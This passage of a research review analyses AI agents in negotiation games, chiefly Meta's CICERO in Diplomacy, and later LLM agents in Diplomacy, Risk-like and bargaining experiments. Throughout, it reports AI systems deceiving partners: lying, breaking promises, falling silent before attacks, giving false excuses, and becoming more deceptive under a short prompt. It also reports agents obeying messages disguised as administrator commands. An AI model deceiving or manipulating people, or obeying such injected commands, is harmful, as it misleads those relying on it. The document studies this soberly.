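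Simulations like these may understate the value of talking to people. Copies of CICERO share the same planner and the same model of normal human play, so they can predict each other fairly well without asking. People are harder to predict, and a question or a promise can settle what they will do. People were also two and a half times as likely to persuade another person as to persuade CICERO, and even excellent messages will have little effect if the recipients rarely change their plans.

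Tests against other simulated opponents can overstate the value of messages. Against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32.0% with its messages and 10.8% when it neither sent nor used any. But the number of messages mattered more than their content. When CICERO sent about four times as many, its score rose to 50.4%. Removing the intents and filters that kept its messages sensible didn't lower its score. The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who write to each other a lot are usually allies, so they treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. Among copies of CICERO, sending more messages made almost no difference.

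### Mastered negotiation, or won by tactics?

Meta AI announced CICERO as a breakthrough towards AI that "has mastered" using language to negotiate, persuade and work with people. But according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a study by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO won more through strategy than through communication, in which it still lagged behind people.

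Meta's case for CICERO rests partly on examples. In one from *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, CICERO played Germany and was at war with France, which had taken Munich. CICERO offered peace if France returned Munich and left Holland alone. France asked for Liverpool and London in exchange, CICERO accepted, and France agreed to withdraw. CICERO could therefore bargain over several demands at once, but because Meta chose the examples, they don't show how often it succeeded.

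"Mastered" is too strong a word for CICERO's negotiation, because it persuaded people about half as often as other people did and coordinated fewer moves with its partners. Its high scores don't contradict this, since a player with very good orders can score highly despite negotiating less well.

The evidence also does not support the opposite claim, that messages contributed almost nothing. CICERO did worse in simulations without messages, and the talks in the league led to more coordinated moves. A program that never replied to human players might have found no allies, in which case messages could be necessary for winning even if they were no better than anyone else's.

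It may also be wrong to treat tactics and negotiation as separate abilities. In a test game described by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO played France, one of the researchers played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. CICERO told Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead, and Turkey objected that these were "impossible targets". CICERO then set out the moves that would make an attack possible, and Turkey replied "hm, you're right". CICERO won the argument because its planner had found a good plan for Turkey. Together, the results suggest that CICERO was a very strong planner and an adequate negotiator, and that much of its success in negotiation came from having useful plans to offer.

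### How persuasive newer models are

The persuasion results come from a 2022 system whose language model was small even for its time, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. In later experiments outside Diplomacy, language models have been more persuasive than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 with 12,988 participants. Some talked with one of four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4) about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. The models moved opinions by 0.203 scale points on average, and the human advocates by 0.135. Part of the difference may come from the format, since only the chatbots could answer participants' objections.

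Written appeals allow a more even comparison. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), participants read charity appeals written by people or by GPT-4.5 and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. In one experiment the human writers had a background in behavioural science, and in the other they had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. The model's appeals did better than the human ones. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) also describes models as more persuasive than people in direct comparisons, and examines how models use persuasive strategies even when users only want information or advice.

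*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training after the initial stage and the choice of instructions increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. Meta had trained CICERO's language model only to imitate human messages, not to persuade people.

A Diplomacy player has more to lose from being persuaded than a participant in an experiment does. A survey participant loses nothing by changing an opinion, and a donor loses at most a few cents. A Diplomacy player who agrees to help a rival gives up a unit's turn for someone who may attack next, and has good reason to doubt even a well-written message.

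## Whether CICERO was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it an "expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey published in the journal Patterns in 2024. The later paper *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counted CICERO's difficulty with deception among its weaknesses as a player. These accounts differ partly because "honest" can refer to several kinds of behaviour.

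### Lies, broken commitments, silences and excuses

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example of deception from one of the 2024 games, in which the person playing Italy assured CICERO, playing Turkey, that Italy was open to working together against Austria.

A player breaks a commitment by stating or agreeing to a move and then not making it, whatever the reason. In one game, a person playing France agreed to stay out of Burgundy and then moved there. The player had marked the message as truthful when sending it, so the promise may have been sincere.

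Strategic silence contains no false statement. A player who wants to hide a planned attack from an ally can stop writing to them, and the ally may then assume that their last agreement still holds.

A false excuse is an untrue account of something that has already happened. For example, a player who breaks a promise might falsely claim to have mistyped an order. This excuse is a lie even if the player meant the promise when making it.

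It is hard to say what a program believes, but CICERO had an explicit plan. We can therefore call a message about CICERO's own moves a lie if it contradicted CICERO's plan at the time. This test doesn't work for messages on other subjects, such as why CICERO had not replied to somebody.

*AI Deception* defines deception more broadly, as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the program to have beliefs or goals. All four kinds of behaviour can meet it if they form a regular pattern.

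### How a true message becomes false

CICERO kept recalculating its plan during the talks, so a promise could match the plan when CICERO made it and contradict the plan two minutes later. Suppose that CICERO is Austria, that Italy is helping it into Bohemia, and that Italy wants help taking Bulgaria in return. The talks last five minutes:

| Time left | Event | CICERO's plan for its army in Serbia |
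|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | Italy asks for support into Bulgaria | Support Italy |
| 4:00 | CICERO promises the support | Support Italy |
| 2:00 | Russia offers to help CICERO's army into Rumania | Move to Rumania |
| 1:30 | CICERO accepts Russia's offer | Move to Rumania |
| 0:00 | The players reveal their orders, and Italy's attack fails | Move to Rumania |

When CICERO made the promise to Italy, it planned to keep it, so the promise was not a lie. CICERO broke it only when the orders were revealed. But for the last two minutes, Italy was relying on a promise that CICERO no longer planned to keep, and a considerate partner would have warned Italy.

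CICERO's design made such a warning unlikely. The network that decided when to write had no access to CICERO's plans, according to Brown and colleagues, so a change of plan did not prompt a message. A message from Russia also did not trigger a new decision about whether to write to Italy. Even if the language model had drafted a warning, the value filter might have removed it, since Italy could have responded by withdrawing its support in Bohemia.

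Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even without intent to deceive, because the other player acts on a false belief. This definition seems too broad for a single case, which could happen to any player in a five-minute negotiation. It is more reasonable for a program that tends not to correct its partners' beliefs when doing so would put it at a disadvantage.

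### The charge of planned deception

Park and colleagues examined Meta's records of CICERO's games and reported many examples of deception. They considered a commitment honest only if the speaker meant it when making it and then kept it, and they argued that CICERO had failed at both.

Their main example of an insincere promise comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England against any such invasion. Once England had accepted the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

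Park and colleagues need four premises to show that this was planned and systematic deception: CICERO agreed to the attack before it made the promise, the promise was false when CICERO sent it, CICERO made the promise in order to leave England exposed, and CICERO regularly behaved this way.

The order of the messages supports the premise that the agreement with Germany came first. Park and colleagues argue that this order also proves the promise was false from the start. They say CICERO had already planned the betrayal, so it can't have changed its mind after allying with England.

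This argument rules out a single change of plan, but CICERO could change its plan many times in a turn. After talking to Germany, it might have planned to attack, then switched to cooperating after talking to England, and later switched back. The attack could also have been meant for a later turn, for which CICERO had no planned orders. A promise to defend England could therefore have matched CICERO's orders for that turn while contradicting what it had arranged with Germany.

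Comparing the promise with the intent CICERO used to write it would settle the matter. If the intent included an attack on the North Sea, the promise was a lie that got past the filters. This is quite possible, since the filter for contradictions missed about a third of them in Meta's test. Hostile plans also posed a particular risk. Bakhtin and colleagues noted that people rarely describe such plans honestly, so the language model had few honest examples to imitate.

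The premise about CICERO's purpose is the weakest. *AI Deception* says CICERO planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that a player would leave itself undefended, but no part of the program could make such a plan. The planner chose moves, and CICERO accounted for the effects of its messages on the current turn only.

The value filter could still have favoured a deceptive message. If CICERO planned to enter the North Sea that turn, a reassuring message to England would have scored better than one that put England on its guard. The program could therefore select a message for its misleading effect without a longer plan to deceive. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated", which is too strong. But their definition of deception doesn't require premeditation, so the example could still be part of a deceptive pattern.

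They cite several more cases as evidence of a pattern. As France, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, and soon afterwards proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. These are good examples of betrayal, but a broken agreement doesn't show that CICERO was insincere when it agreed. CICERO's explanation to Russia is also poor evidence of its reasons, because the language model wrote such explanations without access to the planner's calculations.

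### Why a few transcripts don't give a rate

CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. Park and colleagues describe the messages they published from the North Sea game as "selected", and they don't report how many messages they checked or what share were deceptive. A few transcripts can show that deception occurred, but not how often.

Whether that matters depends on the claim. Park and colleagues also quote a statement from Meta's side that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, which one clear counterexample would refute. "Largely honest" is a claim about proportions, so it can be true even if CICERO sometimes lied.

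Meta's test of this filter on an early version of CICERO allows a very rough estimate. The filter would have let through seven contradictory messages and about 755 others, so about 0.9% of the messages that passed would have been contradictory. At that rate, CICERO would have sent almost 50 contradictory messages in the league, or slightly more than one per game. Anyone searching the records could therefore expect to find dozens of examples, even if CICERO described its plans accurately 99% of the time. (The final version may have done better or worse than the early one.)

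The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* objects that Meta's original article flagged none of the deceptions that Park and colleagues later reported. The article acknowledged that CICERO occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans", but it treated these as mistakes and did not report how many occurred in the league.

In response, a Meta spokesperson quoted by FinTech Weekly called CICERO "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said that Meta had no plans to use the research. The response did not address the transcripts. It is relevant to how much harm CICERO might do outside the game, but not to whether CICERO deceived the people it played with.

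Noam Brown was more direct when CICERO came out, saying in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out its most extreme forms. This is more modest than the claim that CICERO never backstabs anyone, and it fits the evidence better.

### Counting broken commitments

The 2024 games provide rates of broken commitments, which the transcripts lack. Wongkamjan and colleagues used their language-parsing program to find moves that a player had promised, including by agreeing to someone else's proposal. The program counted a broken commitment if the player's final orders didn't include the promised move.

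The last column below is an estimate that corrects for the program's errors:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.5% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.3% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The correction matters because the detector's precision was only 0.51, so about half of the broken commitments it reported were not real. Experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector caught 20 of them, a recall of 0.71, but also raised 19 false alarms among the other 4,764 messages, a rate of 0.4%. If these error rates are the same for every sender, then

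true rate = (detected rate − 0.4%) / (0.71 − 0.004)

For CICERO's messages to people, this gives (0.76 − 0.4)/0.71, or about 0.5%. The false alarms make up a larger share of CICERO's count than of the human counts, so removing them widens the gap. People would then have broken commitments two to three times as often per message as CICERO did.

But the detector's error rate may have been different for CICERO than for people. The detector sometimes output a made-up move when a player replied with only a few words, such as "Sure". CICERO had a filter against runs of short messages, which removed 10% of its drafts in one sample, so people may have sent more of these short replies. If 70% of the detections were real for CICERO but only 40% for people writing to CICERO, both corrected rates would be about 0.5%. The expert sample mixed messages from people and CICERO, and Wongkamjan and colleagues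 don't report separate error rates for the two.

In one false alarm, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy replied that it would retreat there if Turkey dislodged the Italian army. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a broken commitment when Italy did not go there.

Counting broken commitments per message also favours a player who sends more messages. Each copy of CICERO sent about 205 messages per game, and each person sent about 107. Per game, 1.3 broken commitments were detected for each copy of CICERO and 1.4 for each person, which is hardly any difference. The best measure would be broken commitments per promise, but the study doesn't give the number of promises each side made.

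These figures are evidence against the claim that CICERO was an unusually treacherous player, but they don't show that it was much more reliable than people. They cover only promises about particular moves, so the detector would probably have missed an open-ended promise to defend England and most agreements to form an alliance.

### The lies people told and the lies they suspected

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to mark their own messages as truthful or deceptive. Deceptive messages could include broken promises, false claims about other players, hedging about an alliance and anything else the sender considered deceptive. People marked 273 messages to CICERO and 45 to other people as deceptive.

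The paper divides both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This makes the two rates hard to compare, because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. Each number should be divided by the messages to that kind of recipient:

| Recipient | Messages marked as lies | Share of all human messages, as reported | Share of messages to that recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
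| CICERO | 273 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Other people | 45 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

By the reported figures, people lied to CICERO six times as often as they lied to each other. The corrected ratio is 2.7, though the difference is still about three percentage points. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

People marked 5.3% of their messages to CICERO as lies, but the detector found broken commitments in only 1.2%. Many of the lies must therefore have concerned something other than a particular move, such as whether two countries were allies. Nobody labelled CICERO's messages this way, so the study has no comparable figure for CICERO's lies. The study's conclusion that people were "more deceptive" than CICERO is well supported only for broken commitments.

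The players had the opposite impression. They judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In the survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that human players had communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players had.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Of the 2,276 messages that people sent each other, recipients suspected 162 and senders had marked 45 as lies, but only five messages were in both groups. If recipients had picked 162 messages at random, they would have found about three lies. Experts reviewed a sample of the messages that people received from both human players and CICERO, and agreed with the recipient's suspicion in only five of 289 cases.

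The higher figure for CICERO is better read as a measure of distrust, since players knew some of their opponents were programs. CICERO also sometimes contradicted itself, and a player can easily mistake a confused message for a dishonest one. This distrust puts a negotiator at a disadvantage whether or not it is deserved.

### Silences and missed messages

In *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes two habits that these counts do not include. He says CICERO generally did not lie about what it was doing, but it stopped writing to players once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would clearly dislike. It also sometimes stopped writing to an ally who rejected its plan and proposed a worse one.

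Zijlstra's explanation for CICERO's silence is that the language model drafted messages that were honest about CICERO's intentions, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. But that filter removed at most three of every eight drafts, so other filters must have removed the rest, unless CICERO never tried to write.

The second possibility is plausible because the network that decided whether to send a message had learned from people, who often ignore proposals they dislike. Brown and colleagues tested it on 59 messages, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time about whether to reply. CICERO's rules also made it write to players it planned to cooperate with, but after the first two game years no similar rule made it write to players it planned to attack. CICERO could therefore fall silent without calculating that an honest message would hurt its position, and Zijlstra's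 account does not show how many of its silences were strategic.

CICERO made the excuse about not seeing a message in time at the start of the next turn, if it was still working with the player it had annoyed. It often added "otherwise I would have changed my orders". Both statements were false unless the message had arrived in the last few seconds, because CICERO took account of incoming messages when it planned and had chosen its orders anyway.

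None of the honesty measures applied to this excuse. The contradiction filter compared draft messages with CICERO's planned orders, and an apology for the previous turn doesn't contradict them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that intents could not control how CICERO explained its actions. Zijlstra thinks the language model learned the apology from people, who often say something similar after a silence.

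Park and colleagues mention that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of its data. Meta used that subset to train only the model that labelled messages with plans. The language model that wrote to players learned from the full collection of human messages, including lies and excuses, so the use of the truthful subset does not rule out dishonesty in CICERO's messages.

CICERO also gave a false excuse that had nothing to do with strategy. Its computers failed for ten minutes during one game, and when a player later asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a "bald-faced lie" that may have increased the player's trust. But a model that imitates human players and has no information about the failure would probably have invented some human reason whether or not it helped. Meta's list of blocked words was meant to prevent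 such inventions and removed ten of 1,330 drafts in one sample, but it did not block this message.

The apology for missed messages is stronger evidence of deception. Zijlstra says that CICERO used it "quite often" and that players tended to believe it, which improved CICERO's position. This comes close to the definition in *AI Deception*, since it was a regular pattern that produced false beliefs and helped CICERO win. But the evidence is one team member's recollection, without a count, and CICERO may have picked up the habit almost entirely through imitation.

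### What "honest by design" covered

Meta's main honesty measure was to give the language model CICERO's real orders for the current turn. How far it could keep a message honest depended on the subject:

| Subject of the message | What kept it honest |
|---|---|
| CICERO's orders this turn | The planned orders and a filter for contradictions |
| CICERO's orders next turn | A prediction of what people would discuss, which CICERO did not have to follow |
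| Promises about later turns | Nothing specific |
| What other players had said or planned | Filters for nonsense, which did not check whether CICERO was sincere |
| Reasons and excuses for past moves | The same filters |
| CICERO's identity and personal life | A list of blocked words and phrases |

The table also shows why the same program could seem honest to its designers and deceptive to its critics. Bakhtin and colleagues focused on whether messages matched the current plan. Most of the examples from Park and colleagues involve longer-term agreements or CICERO's statements about itself, which the plan controlled little or not at all.

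The word "helpful" also needs qualifying. Among the moves another player might plausibly make, CICERO suggested the one that was best for itself. Its suggestions were therefore usually reasonable for its partners, but it did not choose them for their benefit.

Meta had practical reasons for making CICERO honest. Brown told Popular Science that earlier, more deceptive versions had played badly, and Zijlstra points out that each lie makes a player harder to trust. But a program that is honest because honesty helps it win has no such reason to correct another player's false belief when that belief is useful to it. The value filter also put winning first, since it could remove a truthful warning that would hurt CICERO's position.

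The experiment itself created one false belief, because the people in the 2022 league did not know that they were playing with a program, although the website had told users that it took part in AI research. Brown and colleagues wanted to test whether CICERO could pass as human. They also expected players to treat a known program differently, since some players in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it. The researchers told all the participants afterwards and asked for consent before publishing their conversations. During the games, CICERO could not have explained a computer failure truthfully without revealing that it was a program.

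"Largely honest" fairly describes what CICERO told people about its orders for the current turn, judged by its plan when it wrote. The available counts are consistent with this, though they measure kept promises rather than sincerity. The phrase doesn't fit CICERO's conduct as a whole, because a partner who received only truthful statements about its current plans could still be misled when those plans changed, when CICERO stopped writing, or when it apologised for supposedly not having seen a message.

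## Language models as negotiators and coalition partners

Meta's CICERO chose its moves first, and its language model then wrote messages to fit them. Most negotiating agents built in 2025 and 2026 have no such link between messages and moves. A single general-purpose language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a description of the situation, writes the agent's messages and later picks its moves in response to a separate request. The model usually sees the earlier messages when it picks the moves, so a promise can influence them, but nothing ensures that the moves match the promise unless the builder adds a check.

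Agents based on general-purpose language models are much easier to build than CICERO, which needed a large archive of human games. A general-purpose model needs only a written explanation of the rules, and can bargain over territory in one test and tariffs in the next. However, it has no value function to estimate what a deal is worth, and a few sentences of instructions can change how hard it bargains and how often it keeps its agreements.

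### Full Diplomacy without special training

The open software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets almost any language model play full Diplomacy. It turns the board into text and lists each unit's legal moves, the nearest enemies and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't own. A model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game for about $1.

In the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, one of these small models. Players had three rounds of messages per turn, and the games stopped after 1925. The score adds the years survived (apparently counted from 1900), the final number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early. A France that survived to the end with 16 centres would score 41. These are eight of the twelve published scores:

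| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top five models are too close to rank, and all of them faced the same weak opponents. The scores also depend on the prompt. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten when prompted to attack constantly.

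o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to attack them. The evidence for this is weak, because the two leads differ by less than one standard error, according to a rough calculation from the reported p-values.

To measure reliability, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out France's promises in eight games for each of four models and check them against the next orders. The table gives the share of promises that each model broke:

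| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. About a third of this gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Joint attacks, which all four models usually failed to carry out, were the subject of nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises and a quarter of Gemini's.

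The paper attributes the pattern to models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality without taking any specific action, but a promise of support requires one exact order, and the same paper found that untrained models seldom give support orders and often get them wrong. The test counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can't distinguish betrayal from incompetence. We also can't compare these rates with CICERO's, which count broken commitments per message instead of per promise.

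Language models may also obey instructions hidden in an opponent's message. In another experiment, Turkey started with every other player as an enemy and had one round of talks to improve relations. Mistral-Small played all the other countries. Messages disguised as an administrator's commands worked in 31% of attempts and lies worked in 11%, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely helped. An agent that relies on one language model for everything lacks the partial protection against misleading messages that CICERO's planner provided.

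### Human and model negotiating styles

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* sorts messages by eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled messages from about 4,000 human games. Players who used these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The talk may also be a result of success, because a player whose attack is going well has more moves to discuss.

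The researchers then gave three models 1,000 negotiations from human games and asked each to write the next reply. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, used the most human-like mix of tactics, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and then a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought all three closer to human style.

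The models never played a game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new style would help them win. Fine-tuning for style also doesn't connect messages with moves, so a model can learn to sound like a successful ally regardless of the orders it gives.

### A conquest game with human players

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each secretly aims to conquer two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent, but the rules don't enforce any agreements. Players can also place troops on an opponent's territory, which gives them something to trade.

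Forty students and staff at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three models from a pool of six: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers then ran games between models from the same starting positions:

| | People | Average for the model pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
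| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People walked away from more negotiations than the models did and gave less when they agreed. Mak and colleagues' delivery agents similarly accepted poor offers early in training, until they learned that refusing brought higher rewards. A prompted model can't learn this from experience unless its builder stores the results of earlier games.

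People were "significantly less reliable partners" than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but O'Neill and colleagues make this claim about the models in general. The five-point gap between people and the pool of models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Judging from the private reasoning that the models wrote before their messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its opponents more often than the pool did, so a count of kept promises alone would have made it look unusually honest.

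The researchers next changed the agents' instructions and ran each version from 162 starting positions:

| Change | Games won | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | Agreements kept rose from 70.6% to 77.0% |
| Negotiate aggressively | 30.9% | Deals accepted without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5% |
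| Seek more support | 30.9% | Promises of troops received per deal rose from 0.29 to 0.56 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Negotiations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%; agreements kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2% |

A short prompt made deception about four times as common. Promise-keeping fell by only eight points, so most of the added deception was probably about other things, such as the agent's secret objective.

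The effects on winning are less certain. All three prompts meant to improve play raised the win rate, but none of the five differences in win rate would be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The opponents were language models that accept nearly any deal, and even the aggressive negotiators closed 95.1% of their negotiations. People abandon talks more readily, so an agent that made the same demands of them might lose more deals.

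### Announcements and private plans

Simple games with stated payoffs make it easier to see when an agent breaks its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used six such single-round games with three to five players. They told a model which move it had publicly announced, showed it the other players' announcements and asked for its real move. Averaged over nine models, the real move differed from the announced one in 56.6% of cases. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B (29.4%) and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (68.2%), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%.

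The models broke announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when they could gain only at the group's expense. But the researchers had chosen the announcements and told the models to maximise their own payoff. The result shows how little weight models give to promises made in their name, and they may treat promises they make themselves differently.

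In the ten-round games described earlier, each model wrote a private plan, then wrote its own announcement, and then acted. This let Shi and colleagues separate lies from changes of mind, which is hard to do with the published records of CICERO's games. Where models broke nearly all their announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. But in a game where at least one player must volunteer to give up some of its payoff, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned, so most were broken commitments but not lies. A written plan may not reflect everything that determines a model's choice, but it is better evidence of intent than the broken promise alone.

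Some groups contained two different models. One model might treat announcements as commitments while the other ignored them, and the resulting payoff gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The two separately trained versions of DORA had a similar problem, and negotiating in ordinary language evidently doesn't remove it.

Exchanging non-binding messages can make agents change their actions less often. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small models (versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 with 7 to 9 billion parameters). They varied the payoffs and the story around them, and let half the pairs exchange a one-sentence message before each round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with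 them.

Without messages, agents switched actions more often than independent choices could explain. An agent that chose one of its two actions independently each round, with probability p, would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The rate was higher because many agents alternated mechanically, and 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched after every round. Messages mostly stopped this alternation. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Average payoffs rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points per round on a scale from 0 to 5. However, the experiment measured how steadily agents acted, and an agent can act steadily while breaking its promises.

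Newer models also differ in how openly they share what they know. *Four Bridges* (2026) is a game in which only one agent knows that a certain room is deadly. GPT-5.6 Terra was honest most often. When GPT-5.6 Luna was honest, it usually steered the others away without saying why. Claude Sonnet 5 mixed honest and deceptive behaviour in 24% of its games. In 94% of all games, at least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room. Honest behaviour lowered this rate only when the informed agent disclosed the danger.

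### Votes, vetoes and the power to propose

Agents that vote honestly in their own interest can still miss a deal that would help them all. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of one language model bargain on behalf of three groups, each with instructions to earn as much as it could for its own side. One copy could ask for a plan, another made the only offer, and then all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff. In one game, the plans were:

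| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The offer would have given the proposer 77 points, but it needed all three votes. The requesting party voted no because it would have lost nine points, so everyone received the fallback, which gave the proposer 41. A proposer that reasoned backwards from the vote would have predicted the rejection. Only the requested plan and the other compromise give every party more than the fallback, and the proposer does better with the other compromise, which would have given it 57 points.

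Ali played 60 games of this type with Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game the party at risk asked for a plan that would have benefited all three. Without further help, only six games ended in such a deal. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The reminder about needing three votes was the same in both versions, so the count itself made the difference. (In an earlier set of 60 games, a count and reminder together had raised the number from 1 to 37.)

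The model was much better at voting than at proposing. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose rejected all 83 of the others. Even in the version with the count, the proposers did no better than chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them in about 30 of the 60 games. A proposer that put every request to a vote would have offered one in all 60. Agents trained by reinforcement learning would have met such vetoes thousands of times, while the proposer here had one attempt and no memory of other games.

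Ali also compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game was run with and without the explanations accompanying the other parties' proposals, giving 24 votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, all of which left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two passed, and both helped all three groups. Unanimity protected the weakest party by giving it a veto, but in the other 22 cases the groups missed a compromise that would have benefited all three.

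### Deciding which coalition to join

Ali fixed the membership of each group in advance. In Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, the agents chose their own partners. Six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, formed groups to answer questions. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay, join another group or work alone, and one could move. The researchers called the result stable if no agent said it would rather be elsewhere. They ran 2,400 trials, 400 for each of six methods:

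| Method | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% |
| Plain question to the model | 41.8% |
| Each agent joins the group with the best immediate payoff | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Several attempts at reasoning, with a majority vote | 62.7% |
| Structured questions about skills, value and the cost of coordination | 73.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. An agent gave the same answer to the same comparison 64% of the time with the plain question and 86% of the time with the structured questions. If a trial contains five close decisions and each has an 86% chance of being consistent, the chance that all five are consistent is only 47% (0.86⁵).

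But a stable outcome here was not necessarily a sensible one. The researchers calculated a group's value from its members' skills in mathematics, facts and logic:

v(S) = (average of the best score in each skill) − 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3

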